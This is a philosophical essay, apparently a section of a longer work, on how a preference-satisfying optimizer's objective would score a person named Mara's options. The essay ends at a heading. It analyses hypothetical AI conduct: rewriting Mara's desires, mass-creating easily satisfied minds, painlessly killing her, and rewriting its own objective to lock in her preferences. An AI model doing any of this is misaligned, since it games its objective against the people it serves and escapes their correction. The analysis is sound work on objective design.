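Economists argued about created desires decades before philosophers discussed these pills. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. He imagined a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts every morning. Finding him shirts would make sense, but it would make less sense if he had raised the demons himself and every shirt excited them further. Galbraith concluded that the urgency of people's wants can't justify producing more goods if the production makes those wants urgent.

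Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. Few wants besides those for food, shelter and sex are innate, and people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. Hayek also argued that producers try to shape tastes but no single producer determines them, because each competes with the others and with everything else in the consumer's surroundings.

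The first half of Hayek's reply applies to optimizers as well as to advertisers, because a designer who discounted every desire with an outside cause would have almost none left to count. The second half depends on competition between sellers. An optimizer able to carry out REPLACE would determine what Mara wants, with no competitor trying to influence her differently.

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends counting artificially aroused desires. His example is a man who watches late-night infomercials and ends up wanting a vacuum device for cutting hair. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when he gets what he wanted, so the device often does the man no good, because he has stopped wanting it by the time it arrives. The purchase may also break his budget and frustrate other desires. But if he is glad to get the device and stays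 glad, Heathwood thinks he is better off, however the desire began. He argues that calling the desire inauthentic can only mean that it conflicts with many of the man's other desires, and that the total of satisfied and frustrated desires already includes those conflicts.

This seems right about the haircut device. But in Heathwood's account, created desires do harm when they fade or conflict with other desires. An optimizer would avoid both, since both lower its score. The desire that REPLACE gives Mara lasts nine years and conflicts with nothing, because the optimizer removed the desire it would have conflicted with.

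Another argument also counts against preference-affecting views. Suppose an uncle gets a child interested in astronomy and her aunt then gives her a telescope. Most people would say that the aunt did something good for the child and that the uncle did nothing wrong. If arousing the interest was at worst neutral and giving the telescope was good, then an uncle who did both would also have done something good overall. It is hard to see why having the telescope ready from the start should matter. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that arousing the interest was bad enough to cancel the good of the telescope, but that would condemn much of education.

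A better reply is that creating a desire and then satisfying it need not be an improvement overall, even if satisfying the desire is better than leaving it unsatisfied. Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but making promises just to keep them doesn't improve the world. Similarly, if a child already loves astronomy, having a telescope can be better for her than not having one. It does not follow that having both the love and the telescope is better for her than having neither.

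The reply is coherent, but it makes the value of the telescope depend on when someone assesses it. The telescope counts in full once the child has the interest, but the prospect of giving her one is no reason to arouse that interest. This matters in practice because training usually scores a system after it has acted, when any desire it created already exists. A designer who wants the preference-affecting answer therefore has to list the relevant desires before the system acts.

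In a later paper, Heathwood tests Dorsey's rule on a case without pills. A man called Riesen must choose between white and gray paint for his new house. He prefers white, but if he thought about it a little longer, he would prefer gray, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. His preference for gray depends on his decision to keep thinking, so the rule gives it no weight and implies that he should pick white now. Heathwood finds this implausible, because picking white now and thinking longer would serve Riesen's interests equally well. Heathwood suspects that people judge Faith's case differently because they dislike mind-altering pills, because she has wanted to be an astronaut for so long, and because being an astronaut seems a greater achievement.

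The paint case counts against Dorsey's rule, but it is weaker support for the broader claim that changing desires to fit the world is just as reasonable as changing the world to fit desires. Riesen changes his own mind by thinking, and nobody chose the result for him. The rule distinguishes desires only by whether they depend on the action, so it treats his reflection and Faith's pill alike. Any difference between them must lie in how each desire came about.

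A rule that counts only present desires also gives no direct credit for freeing someone from a desire that nothing can satisfy. Zinke's would-be pop star has such a desire, and so does Yu's man who badly wants to be taller. But the man probably also wants to stop minding his height, and the rule does count that desire.

### What each rule does to Mara's options

The table below scores Mara's five options in four ways. The first column of scores counts every desire, as before. The second counts only the desires that exist at the start. The third counts, year by year, only the desires that exist under all five options. The fourth, following Fehige, scores each desire by how far it falls short of complete satisfaction.

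| Policy | All desires | Present desires only | Desires that exist under every policy | Shortfalls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 70 | 30 | 6 | −30 |
| REPLACE | 80 | −100 | −10 | −20 |
| DECEIVE | −100 | −100 | −10 | −200 |
| FREEZE | 60 | 60 | 6 | −40 |
| CREATE | 9,900 | −100 | −10 | −200 |

Fehige's view does not protect Mara from REPLACE, which still scores 10 higher than HELP. Removing a frustrated desire also removes its shortfall, so an optimizer that scored shortfalls would have a reason to remove any desire it could not fully satisfy, and it would score best by leaving her with no desires.

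The third column has the advantage that REPLACE now loses, but it counts very little of Mara's life. The only desire she has under all five policies is her first-year wish to be a pianist, because REPLACE removes that wish afterwards. A policy that helped her for one year and then replaced her wish would also score 6 and tie with HELP. If the optimizer could change her wish in a month, only that month would count. The more power it has over what she wants, the fewer of her desires it has to take into account, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

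Counting only present desires protects Mara most firmly against REPLACE, which drops from 80 to −100. The optimizer can no longer gain by giving her a new wish, because her wish to be a pianist counts fully for all ten years even if she loses it. CREATE also drops to −100, because the minds it would make do not exist yet.

But the same rule lowers HELP from 70 to 30. After five years Mara comes to want to teach, without any prompting, and the optimizer gets no credit for helping her do it. FREEZE keeps its 60 points because it keeps her wanting the career she wanted at the start. An optimizer that follows this rule would therefore choose FREEZE. To put HELP ahead again, the designer has to count Mara's wish to teach before she has it, for a reason that doesn't also apply to the wish REPLACE would give her.

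## Should newly created beings count?

CREATE scores 9,900 although Mara gets nothing from it, because each of the thousand simple minds that the optimizer makes adds 10 points over the ten years. With *n* such minds, the total is

10 × *n* − 100

CREATE ties with HELP at 17 minds and with REPLACE at 18. From 19 on it beats every other option, and with a million minds it scores 9,999,900. Adding more minds always raises the score, so only the optimizer's resources limit how many it creates. The designer therefore has to decide whether the sum should include beings the optimizer creates.

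### What the total rewards

Suppose a mind costs *c* to make and run, and has a wish of strength *s* that the facts meet to degree *v* for *T* years. A budget of *R* pays for *R*/*c* such minds, which together add

(*R* / *c*) × *s* × *v* × *T*

The optimizer can raise this figure by designing the minds to need fewer resources, or to have wishes that are stronger or easier to meet. Humans score poorly because they take many resources to keep alive and want things that are hard to provide. If the resources that HELP uses for Mara would support more than 17 simple minds, the optimizer does better by using them for those minds instead.

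The essayist niplav (2023) imagines breeders who use genetic editing to produce people with an extremely strong preference for having been born. A theory that counts the preferences of possible people seems to require creating as many of these people as possible, as soon as possible, even though they might not enjoy life. The being that most wants to exist need not resemble a person, and might be "a very fast rotating blob of strange matter".

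A newly created being might not have to be conscious to count. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness (2024)* argues that if satisfying desires is good for whoever has them, things can go well or badly for some individuals with no capacity for consciousness. If that is right, an optimizer could create beings with desires to satisfy and save the resources needed to make them conscious.

### Replacing those who exist

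In CREATE, Mara is alive and frustrated, which lowers the total by 100 points. If the optimizer killed her painlessly at the start, the total would rise to 10,000, because the yearly sum doesn't count wishes that nobody has any longer. Even if 50 points were deducted once for frustrating her wish to live, killing her would still score higher than neglecting her.

*Taking Life*, a chapter of Singer's *Practical Ethics* (2011), discusses this problem in connection with eating meat. The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". If nobody ate pigs, farmers would not breed them, so the benefit to the next pig supposedly makes up for the loss to the one killed. Singer calls this the replaceability argument, which holds that killing an animal is acceptable if another takes its place and has a life as pleasant as the first would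 have had.

The argument follows from what Singer calls the total view, which counts everyone who would ever exist, including those the agent chooses to create. He compares beings on this view to receptacles for something valuable, so that breaking one does not matter if the contents go into another. He also points out that if creating happy lives is good, it seems people should make way for small happy animals, such as mice, because the planet could support many more of them.

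Singer wanted to show that people, at least, are not replaceable. A person wants to go on living, so killing her frustrates a preference, while a being with no conception of its own future has no such preference. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this doesn't help a theory that maximizes total preference satisfaction. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" Hart is right about a theory that simply adds up satisfaction, because enough new satisfied minds would outweigh Mara's wish to live, however strong it is.

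### Preferences as debts

Singer replied that satisfying an existing preference is good, but that creating a preference and then satisfying it is different. People don't make themselves thirsty just because they have plenty of water. They may take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but only because they already want the pleasure of eating. If satisfying a new preference only cancels the debt incurred by creating it, as his debit view holds, the optimizer can't make up for killing Mara by creating the thousand minds and satisfying their preferences.

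Fehige argues at length for the same view, which he calls antifrustrationism, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). He summarizes it as "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

The debit view is appealing partly because it explains a common judgment about having children. Most people think it wrong to conceive a child who will suffer for a year or two and then die, but don't think anyone has a duty to conceive a child who will be happy. On the debit view, the first child's life makes things worse because it leaves preferences that can never be satisfied, while the second child's life, if every preference is satisfied, makes things neither better nor worse. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities*, a forum post, bases this difference on the idea that an interest gives us reason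 to satisfy it, not to create it.

The main objection extends the view from a single life to whole worlds. If satisfied preferences add nothing to a world's value and frustrated ones reduce it, then an empty world, with no preferences in it, is never worse than any other, and it is better than any world in which somebody fails to get something she wants.

Singer tests the debit view with two imaginary universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any sentient life. In the Peopled Universe, several billion self-aware beings have love, friendship, meaningful work, and music and literature as good as Mozart's and Shakespeare's, but they are mortal and cannot satisfy all their desires. The debit view ranks the Nonsentient Universe higher, but it seems obvious to Singer that the Peopled Universe is better.

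One reply is to accept the ranking. Singer grants that a preference utilitarian could call the two universes equally good and attribute people's reluctance to an evolved instinct to reproduce and care for children. Knutsson, who thinks population ethics already has satisfactory answers, stresses that people's starting intuitions about such questions differ widely. That is a good reason not to treat Singer's reaction as proof, but it doesn't make the ranking safe for a machine to act on. An optimizer, unlike a philosopher who prefers the empty world, might be able to bring that world about. Under a rule that scores only shortfalls, killing Mara painlessly would score 0, while HELP scores −30.

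A defender of the debit view can answer that killing someone leaves a large debt because it frustrates their wish to live. This protects Mara if the debt exceeds 30 and the optimizer has to count it. But the optimizer could first remove her wish to live, as REPLACE removes her wish to be a pianist. It would also have a reason to prevent births, and preventing them frustrates no wish of the people who are never born.

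Singer himself replies by adding a second kind of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences. He suggests that the Peopled Universe is better because it contains desirable kinds of consciousness, which may include love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. He admits that a theory with two kinds of value has to explain how to trade one against the other. A designer who follows him also has to list the desirable kinds of consciousness, although the preference objective was meant to make such a list unnecessary.

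McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally “Replaceable”?*, argues that the combination still fails. Everyone's life contains frustrations, so if creating people is ever permissible, the preference-independent value in their lives must be able to outweigh those frustrations. But then enough of that value in enough new lives could also outweigh one person's frustrated desire to live, and people would be replaceable, at least by larger numbers of new people. Singer could avoid this by holding that no amount of preference-independent value ever outweighs a frustration, but then it would again be wrong to have children.

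Singer had already conceded part of this. In his reply to critics of the chapter, in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life* (2011), he agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He wrote that the debit view rules out replacing someone with a being whose life is only as good, but does not rule out killing someone to make room for a much better life. According to McMahan, Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism for the hedonistic kind.

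McMahan also rejects the debit view as an account of what is good for a person. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if the person is going to be alive anyway, and categorical desires, which give her a reason to stay alive. A desire for water is usually conditional, and McMahan grants that satisfying it often only removes a lack. A desire to write a novel might be categorical. Everyone starts life with no desires, so if satisfying a desire only returned a person to zero, getting what she wants could never raise her life above zero. This is a serious problem for anyone who accepted the desire theory because they think it is good for people to get what they want.

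### Counting only those who exist anyway

A designer can exclude CREATE more directly by counting only beings who exist, or will exist, whatever the optimizer does. Singer calls this the prior existence view. Some preference-affecting views place the same restriction on desires. Next year's babies can count if they will be born under every policy.

The table compares this rule with the plain total and with the sum of shortfalls based on Fehige's view. It includes variants of CREATE in which the new minds get less of what they want, and it assumes that death adds no frustration of its own.

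| Policy | All beings | Shortfalls only | Only beings who exist anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 70 | −30 | 70 |
| REPLACE | 80 | −20 | 80 |
| CREATE, new wishes fully met | 9,900 | −200 | −100 |
| CREATE, new wishes met at 0.9 | 8,900 | −1,200 | −100 |
| CREATE, new wishes wholly frustrated | −10,100 | −20,200 | −100 |
| Kill Mara painlessly, create nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, HELP scores well above CREATE and above killing Mara, although REPLACE still scores highest. But all three versions of CREATE score −100 there, so the rule gives the optimizer no reason to avoid making a thousand minds that get nothing they want. It would make them if doing so saved it any effort. Singer and McMahan both regard this as a decisive fault.

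A natural fix is to count a new being only if its life is worse than nothing. The version with frustrated minds then drops to −10,100, and the other two stay at −100. This ranks the three versions correctly in Mara's case, but it fails when different choices bring different people into existence.

Singer takes an example from Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her child will have a condition that makes its life considerably worse, though still worth living, unless she takes a harmless pill. A second woman, not yet pregnant, learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same condition, but that a child conceived later will not. If the first doesn't take the pill and the second doesn't wait, most people would say both did wrong. Yet only the first woman's child could have been better off. The second woman's child exists only because she didn't wait, so the rule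 gives no weight to its condition. The patch doesn't help either, because the child's life is worth living.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a society keeps burning cheap fuel. People living centuries from now will be worse off than the people who would have lived if it had stopped. But energy policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. The people living in the warmer world would not have existed otherwise, so burning the fuel is the better choice under a rule that counts only people who would exist either way. An optimizer that reshaped a whole economy would affect births even more widely. Within a few generations, almost everyone's existence would depend on which policy it chose, so the more it changed, the fewer people the rule would require it to consider.

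Singer thinks these cases support the total view. McMahan replies that they support much less, because the same number of people exist whichever option the agent takes, whereas replacement changes the number. Suppose that having a child who will live to 80, instead of a different child who would live only to 60, matters as much as giving a 60-year-old another twenty years. It does not follow that creating someone who will live for 60 years matters as much as saving a 20-year-old who would then live to 80, although each adds sixty years of life. A designer could therefore compare the quality of future lives when their number is fixed, and still refuse to let additional lives offset harm to existing people. She would then need another rule for policies that change both the number of people and who they are, as most large policies do. Elliott Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting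 Views*, argues that every view on which we may, but need not, create people with good lives faces a dilemma over such cases.

Gustafsson (2024) notes in *The Need for Merely Possible People* that if we count only people who actually exist at some time, the verdict depends on what the agent does. If the optimizer chooses HELP, the thousand minds never exist and CREATE scores −100. If it chooses CREATE, they do exist and CREATE scores 9,900, so choosing CREATE is what justifies it. Gustafsson also gives a case in which the rule prescribes choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter.

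Existing people's preferences can also bring new beings back into the sum. niplav imagines someone who wants as many instances of this very preference as possible to exist. If the copies count once they exist, the optimizer has an incentive to fill the universe with them. The designer can prevent this by fixing the list of preferences at one moment, but she then has to decide which moment to use.

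McMahan concludes that weighing interests cannot by itself rule out replacing existing people with new ones. He thinks an existing person's interest gives a stronger reason than the same benefit to someone who would not otherwise exist, but a large enough number of new people could still outweigh it. So he adds a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He thinks this constraint is strong enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice, though it is not absolute. That is a weak guarantee against replacement by an optimizer, which may be able to create far more minds than any human could.

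### Minds built to be satisfied

Software may make CREATE less far-fetched. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss artificial minds that could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. Such minds might copy themselves quickly, cost little to run, think faster than people, and have preferences that are very strong or take very few resources to satisfy. Nozick's "utility monster" gains so much from every resource that utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large number of digital minds could have the same effect, even if none of them had a better life than a human.

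"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests that sharing could avoid most of the conflict. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, total preference satisfaction would be almost as high as if digital minds had everything, and humans could still be very rich because the economy would be so much larger. This compromise is attractive when the parties have to agree, but an optimizer that maximized the total would still give the last 0.01 per cent to the digital minds.

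A system built to satisfy preferences would also have a reason to make servants. A mind whose strongest desire is to do someone's laundry would satisfy both its own desire and that person's by doing it. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that making artificial people with such desires need not wrong them, because they would spend their lives doing what they want, and their desires would have no worse an origin than human desires, which come from genes and upbringing that nobody chose.

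In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a space probe with a humanlike mind, built to want above all to fly into the sun and send back data as it burns. They argue that an artificial mind with the moral standing of a human should have a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing such minds to be willing servants violates their autonomy.

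The probe gets exactly what it wants, so adding up its satisfied preferences reveals nothing wrong. If it had a sense of its own worth, it would probably score lower, because it would have a reason to hesitate. Singer describes a parallel case about replaceability, in which parents have clones of their children made with the minds of infants, kept happy, and painlessly killed for their organs. A defender could say that the clones benefit from the demand for organs, just as Stephen said pigs benefit from the demand for bacon. Few people would accept this justification, which suggests that the fact that a being exists because it is useful does not settle how anyone may treat it.

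In 2026, participants in an online discussion of AI safety considered training AI systems to have preferences that people could easily satisfy, such as wanting a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk. If the only beings who count are those who will exist whatever we choose, satisfying such a system's preferences is no reason to build it, but the wishes of the people it would serve are still a reason.

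## Which moment's desires count when people change

Whether HELP or FREEZE scores higher depends on which moment's desires the designer uses, because Mara comes to want to teach under HELP and never comes to want this under FREEZE. The designer could use the desires Mara has when the optimizer starts work, or those she has when each event happens. The designer could also count every desire Mara ever has, or combine her desires from different times with different weights. Bricker, in *Prudence* (1980), raises the same difficulty about a person planning for himself. Whether he lives prudently depends on his concept of the good, which changes as he does.

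### Abandoned wishes

Parfit recalled that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. When he was older and had lost the desire, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. R. M. Hare described a boy who longs to be an engine driver and is unexpectedly offered the job at 18, when he has a doctorate in Greek literature ahead of him. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision even partly on what he wanted ten years ago. He used this as an objection to utilitarians who add up satisfied desires, because their method doesn't explain why past desires shouldn't count.

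In Dorsey's harsher example, someone in January 2010 wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he loses the desire and comes to dread the climb, and in 2012 other people force him up the mountain. If the old desire still counts, the climb does him some good, but it is hard to say when. Dorsey answers that it benefits him in 2010, when he had the desire. *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) questions whether benefits need a date at all, but treats the time of the desire as the more sensible choice. Donald Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying a desire someone has given up improves his past well-being. For a designer, the date matters less than the climb counting as a benefit, because an optimizer that counted the old desire would have some reason to force him up, and would do so if the old desire was stronger than the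 new dread.

Counting only the desires a person has when the event happens gives the expected answer in all these cases. Nobody has to write poems, drive trains or climb mountains because of a wish he no longer has. Much of the rule's appeal is that it also gives HELP full credit for Mara's years of teaching. But the same rule produced her original scores, on which REPLACE beats HELP by 80 to 70. It lets an optimizer choose an event first and then create the desire for it. The optimizer could send the reluctant climber to Everest and restore his desire to climb it on the morning of the climb.

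Hare distinguished between what a person wants now for now and what she wants now for later. Mara may now want both to practise this evening and to be giving concerts in eight years. What she will want in eight years, for that time, is a third kind of want. On Hare's account, prudence requires satisfying her present wants about the present and her future wants about the future, while setting aside her present wants about the future. The young Parfit's wish to be a poet therefore gets no weight. But Mara's objection to REPLACE is also a present want about the future, so setting aside all such wants removes her protection too.

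Some desires about the future apply only if the person still has them when the time comes. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the example of a bachelor who wants to be married, but only if he would still want it once married. Ideals do not have this condition, so someone who now wants to be honest and healthy in later life wants this even if he becomes dishonest and lazy. An optimizer that made him lazy and then satisfied his lazy wishes would act against that earlier desire.

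### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example of such an ideal is a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals as they age, so he signs a document that will transfer the land and that only his wife can cancel. He asks her to promise not to cancel it, even if he later asks her to. Years later, he is no longer a socialist and asks her to cancel the document.

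If only the nobleman's desires at the time of the inheritance count, his wife should cancel the document. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, but Parfit argues that the nobleman can't, because the older man is, in an ethically important sense, not the person to whom she made the promise.

The example is persuasive, perhaps partly because the land would go to peasants. Suppose instead that a young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and then becomes a socialist. Far fewer readers would want her to keep the promise, although the order of events is the same. The nobleman's case also differs from FREEZE because he asked for a restriction on one decision, whereas Mara never asked the optimizer to stop her from changing her mind.

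### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a value, or utility, to each outcome. The person should choose by a weighted average:

value = Σ (weight of each self × that self's utility)

The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Pettigrew came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, a choice that could change what he valued. He does not average beliefs as he does values. A person can rely on her current beliefs about the facts because they should already reflect what she learned earlier, but she has no similar reason to let her current values stand in for those of her other selves.

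One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a job as a conservation officer. She now prefers conservation, which leaves more room for self-direction. But she knows that police work tends to make people value conformity, and that if she joins she will probably come to like the life very much. Given the utilities Pettigrew assigns, the choice depends on how much weight her future self gets.

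| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights | Average with 1/5 on the future self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.33 | 5.2 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She should join the police if her future self as a police officer gets a weight above 1/4, and otherwise take the conservation job.

Pettigrew thinks equal weights are often a mistake, because they favour changing one's values to fit the world. Suppose someone in an oppressive society could either reduce the oppression or come to approve of it. Suppose also that her three selves had the utilities in the table, with approval replacing police work and reform replacing conservation. Equal weights would then favour approval. He calls it intolerable to come to value the oppression. One could give no weight to selves with wicked values, but he notes that this would not help in milder cases,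 where a person merely sells out.

His own suggestion is to give more weight to selves whose values, on the matters at stake, are closer to one's present values. This also stops a future self from prevailing just by wanting something more intensely. Another of his characters, Fernando, can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that at retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. The more strongly the retired Fernando objects, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, and the less weight he gets. If an optimizer tried to override Mara's wish by giving her an enormously strong new one, the new wish would lose weight in the same way. But if the optimizer measured closeness each year from whatever she wanted then, it could change her desires greatly through a series of small changes.

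Past selves can have a claim too. Pettigrew describes a student whose late grandmother sacrificed a great deal for her education. The student may reasonably let her grandmother's hopes influence whether she goes to university. He compares her with a woman who once gave up time with friends to prepare for a life in music, and now wants to study physics. He argues that this woman may likewise give some weight to the wishes of her former self, whose discipline earned her the university place. He also argues that people sometimes owe this to those whose sacrifices have justly benefited them. On this view, the abandoned wish to be a poet has some weight if years of work went into it, while the boy's wish to drive trains has very little.

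Pettigrew mostly treats such considerations as optional for a person setting her own weights. That is reasonable advice for Aneri, but a designer has to set weights for other people, and preference satisfaction alone doesn't supply them. His rule can also rank the same options differently when someone describes the possible outcomes in more detail. His remedy is to describe them finely enough to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about, which would be difficult for an optimizer comparing millions of futures.

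### Judging a life by the person who leads it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, rejects the search for a single set of desires from which to compare lives. His example is someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and will prefer being married if he doesn't. Bykvist thinks this person should compare how much he would favour being married if he were married with how much he would favour being single if he were single. On this view, how he would feel about either life while not leading it is irrelevant.

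Bykvist uses numbers to work this out in a companion paper. In one case, a person would detest two possible lives equally (−20 each) while leading the first, and love them equally (20 each) while leading the second. She would be indifferent between them in either life, so a rule based only on which life she prefers gives no reason to choose one over the other. Bykvist's rule is based on her attitude to each life while leading it, which is −20 for the first and 20 for the second. It therefore favors the second life, which seems right.

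In a less comfortable case, she prefers the first life whichever one she leads.

| | Attitude to the first life | Attitude to the second life |
|---|---|---|
| While leading the first life | 0 | −2 |
| While leading the second life | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist compares the 0 she gives the first life while leading it with the 6 she gives the second while leading that one, and concludes that the second is better for her. He accepts that a life can be better for someone even if she would prefer the other life whichever of the two she led.

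This is an attractive account of what makes a life good for someone, but it offers no protection against an optimizer that makes people content by changing what they want. If REPLACE leaves Mara favouring her life more than HELP would, REPLACE gives her the better life, and her present horror at it does not matter. Bykvist did not design the rule for such cases. His model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and he says that it leaves open both conflicts over time and the creation of new desires.

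### Mara's scores again

The table compares four ways of choosing the relevant moment, using the three policies whose ranking depends on that choice. DECEIVE and CREATE both score −100 for Mara herself under all four.

| Policy | First-year desires | Desires held at the time | Every desire, applied to all ten years | Average of ten yearly selves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 30 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
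| REPLACE | −100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| FREEZE | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

HELP scores highest only in the third column. There, her wish to perform still counts after she loses it, so REPLACE loses points throughout for frustrating it, and the new wish only brings the total back to 0. This gives her original wish little protection, since REPLACE would score highest if the optimizer gave her one new wish of any strength above 17, or two of strength 10. Under this rule, the reluctant climber's old desire also counts again.

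The last column follows Pettigrew's method. Each year's Mara judges the whole ten years by what she wants in that year, and the ten judgments have equal weight. Under HELP, the selves who want to perform score the decade at 30 and those who want to teach score it at 40, so HELP cannot score above 40 under any weights. Under REPLACE, the first year's Mara scores the decade at −100 and the rest score it at 100. REPLACE wins if the first year's weight is below 1/5, and FREEZE wins if it is above 1/5. Giving enough extra weight to selves who resemble the present one therefore avoids REPLACE, but the result is FREEZE rather than HELP.

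### Holding people to today's desires

FREEZE is a case of lock-in: it holds a person or society to the preferences of one moment and blocks later change. The obvious objection is that people's desires improve. An optimizer tied to what people wanted in 1800 would still count slaveholders' wish to keep their slaves. *The Desire Machine* considers a compromise that permits a change if the new desires fit together better with the rest of what the person wants. This would rule out sudden replacement, but the paper points out that an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of what she wanted at five, and nobody thinks growing up was a mistake. Coherence is also no test of whether a desire is good, since Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other wishes.

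An agent that serves present desires may have a reason to bring about lock-in even if nobody asks it to. *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* describes an AI that maximizes the total utility of whoever exists when it makes a decision. This AI gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please, but its objective changes whenever someone is born or dies, so it will not keep pursuing the plans it makes today. If it can modify itself, it can better serve its current objective by fixing the list of people whose utility it maximizes. The preferences of those alive at an arbitrary date would then shape the whole future.

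The same thing happens within one life. Suppose the optimizer always serves what Mara wants at the time. In the first year, it foresees that she will come to want to teach and that it will then help her do so, an outcome that scores 30 points lower by her first-year desires. It can avoid that loss by preventing her change of mind, or by rewriting its own objective so that it keeps arranging concerts even after she wants to teach.

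One commenter on the post replied that only a badly programmed AI would do this, because "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. This is partly right. If the objective is defined from the start so that each year's desires decide that year's score, the optimizer gains nothing by freezing it. But it then gains by choosing what the later desires will be, as in REPLACE. So a system that plans ahead has a reason to change Mara under this objective, and a reason to stop her from changing under the other.

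There is still a good case for some stability. Learning an instrument or raising a child takes years, and a helper who dropped each project whenever the person's enthusiasm faded would be of little use. Promises are worth making because they bind even people who later regret them. Fernando expects to want to cancel his pension commitment when he retires, so the commitment would achieve nothing if he could cancel it then.

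Some apparent changes are also lapses. Pettigrew discusses a lifelong atheist who has taken pride in facing death without religion but, terrified on his deathbed, asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks the man's values have not changed and that fear is pulling him away from them. He contrasts this with a woman who converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured on the way home, and also asks for a priest. Most people would say that she should have one. The difference supports holding someone to values he still has, but it doesn't support preventing a conversion. An optimizer would have to distinguish lapses from real changes, and one that stood to gain from FREEZE would have an incentive to classify every change as a lapse.

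Present desires don't always favour staying the same. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and not frivolity, but would like to care about frivolity a little more. This is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Suppose that from the start Mara also wants, with strength 4 a year, to pursue whatever she comes to want without anyone steering her. HELP satisfies this wish for all ten years, so its score by her first-year desires rises from 30 to 70. FREEZE frustrates it for all ten, so its score falls from 60 to 20. A policy that let her come to want teaching but kept her performing would score 60, because it would satisfy the wish for five years and frustrate it for five.

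HELP now ranks highest by Mara's first-year desires, and her wish to teach isn't counted before she has it. But the result depends on what Mara wants at the start. If her wish to follow her own later choices had a strength below 1.5, FREEZE would still beat HELP. Someone with the nobleman's fears might want the opposite of what Mara wants. The optimizer would also need a definition of what counts as steering her.

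## Judging a policy that changes the preferences it is judged by

Governments, firms and AIs often have to rank policies for other people, and the policy they adopt may change what those people want. Suppose an employer must choose between a basic health plan and a full plan that costs more and covers more, and staff get used to whichever plan they have. This example adapts one from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017). The invented numbers below show how both plans rate by the tastes that each one produces.

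| | Tastes of staff used to the basic plan | Tastes of staff used to the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 8 | 5 |
| Full plan | 6 | 7 |

Each plan is best by the preferences it produces. Staff on either plan would vote to keep it, but if the employer moved them to the other, they would soon vote to keep that one. In the next table, each plan is worst by the preferences it produces, because staff on the basic plan worry about bills and staff on the full plan resent the premiums.

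| | Tastes of staff used to the basic plan | Tastes of staff used to the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 6 | 8 |
| Full plan | 7 | 5 |

Now the staff always want to switch plans and always regret switching. An employer who changed the plan every year could truthfully say that the staff had asked for each change.

Standard welfare economics lets us compare numbers within a column, because they describe a single set of tastes, but not across columns. The numbers only record which plan people prefer, so we could double everything in the second column of the first table without changing any choice the staff would make. But doubling would reverse the result when we judge each plan by the tastes it produces. The basic plan wins by 8 to 7 with the original numbers, and the full plan wins by 14 to 8 with the doubled ones.

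Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that tastes are fixed, which leaves only one set of preferences to judge a policy by. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares using preferences that the policy changes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have assumed fixed tastes for so long. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker even proposed that everyone has the same tastes.

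### Looking for a measure that stays fixed

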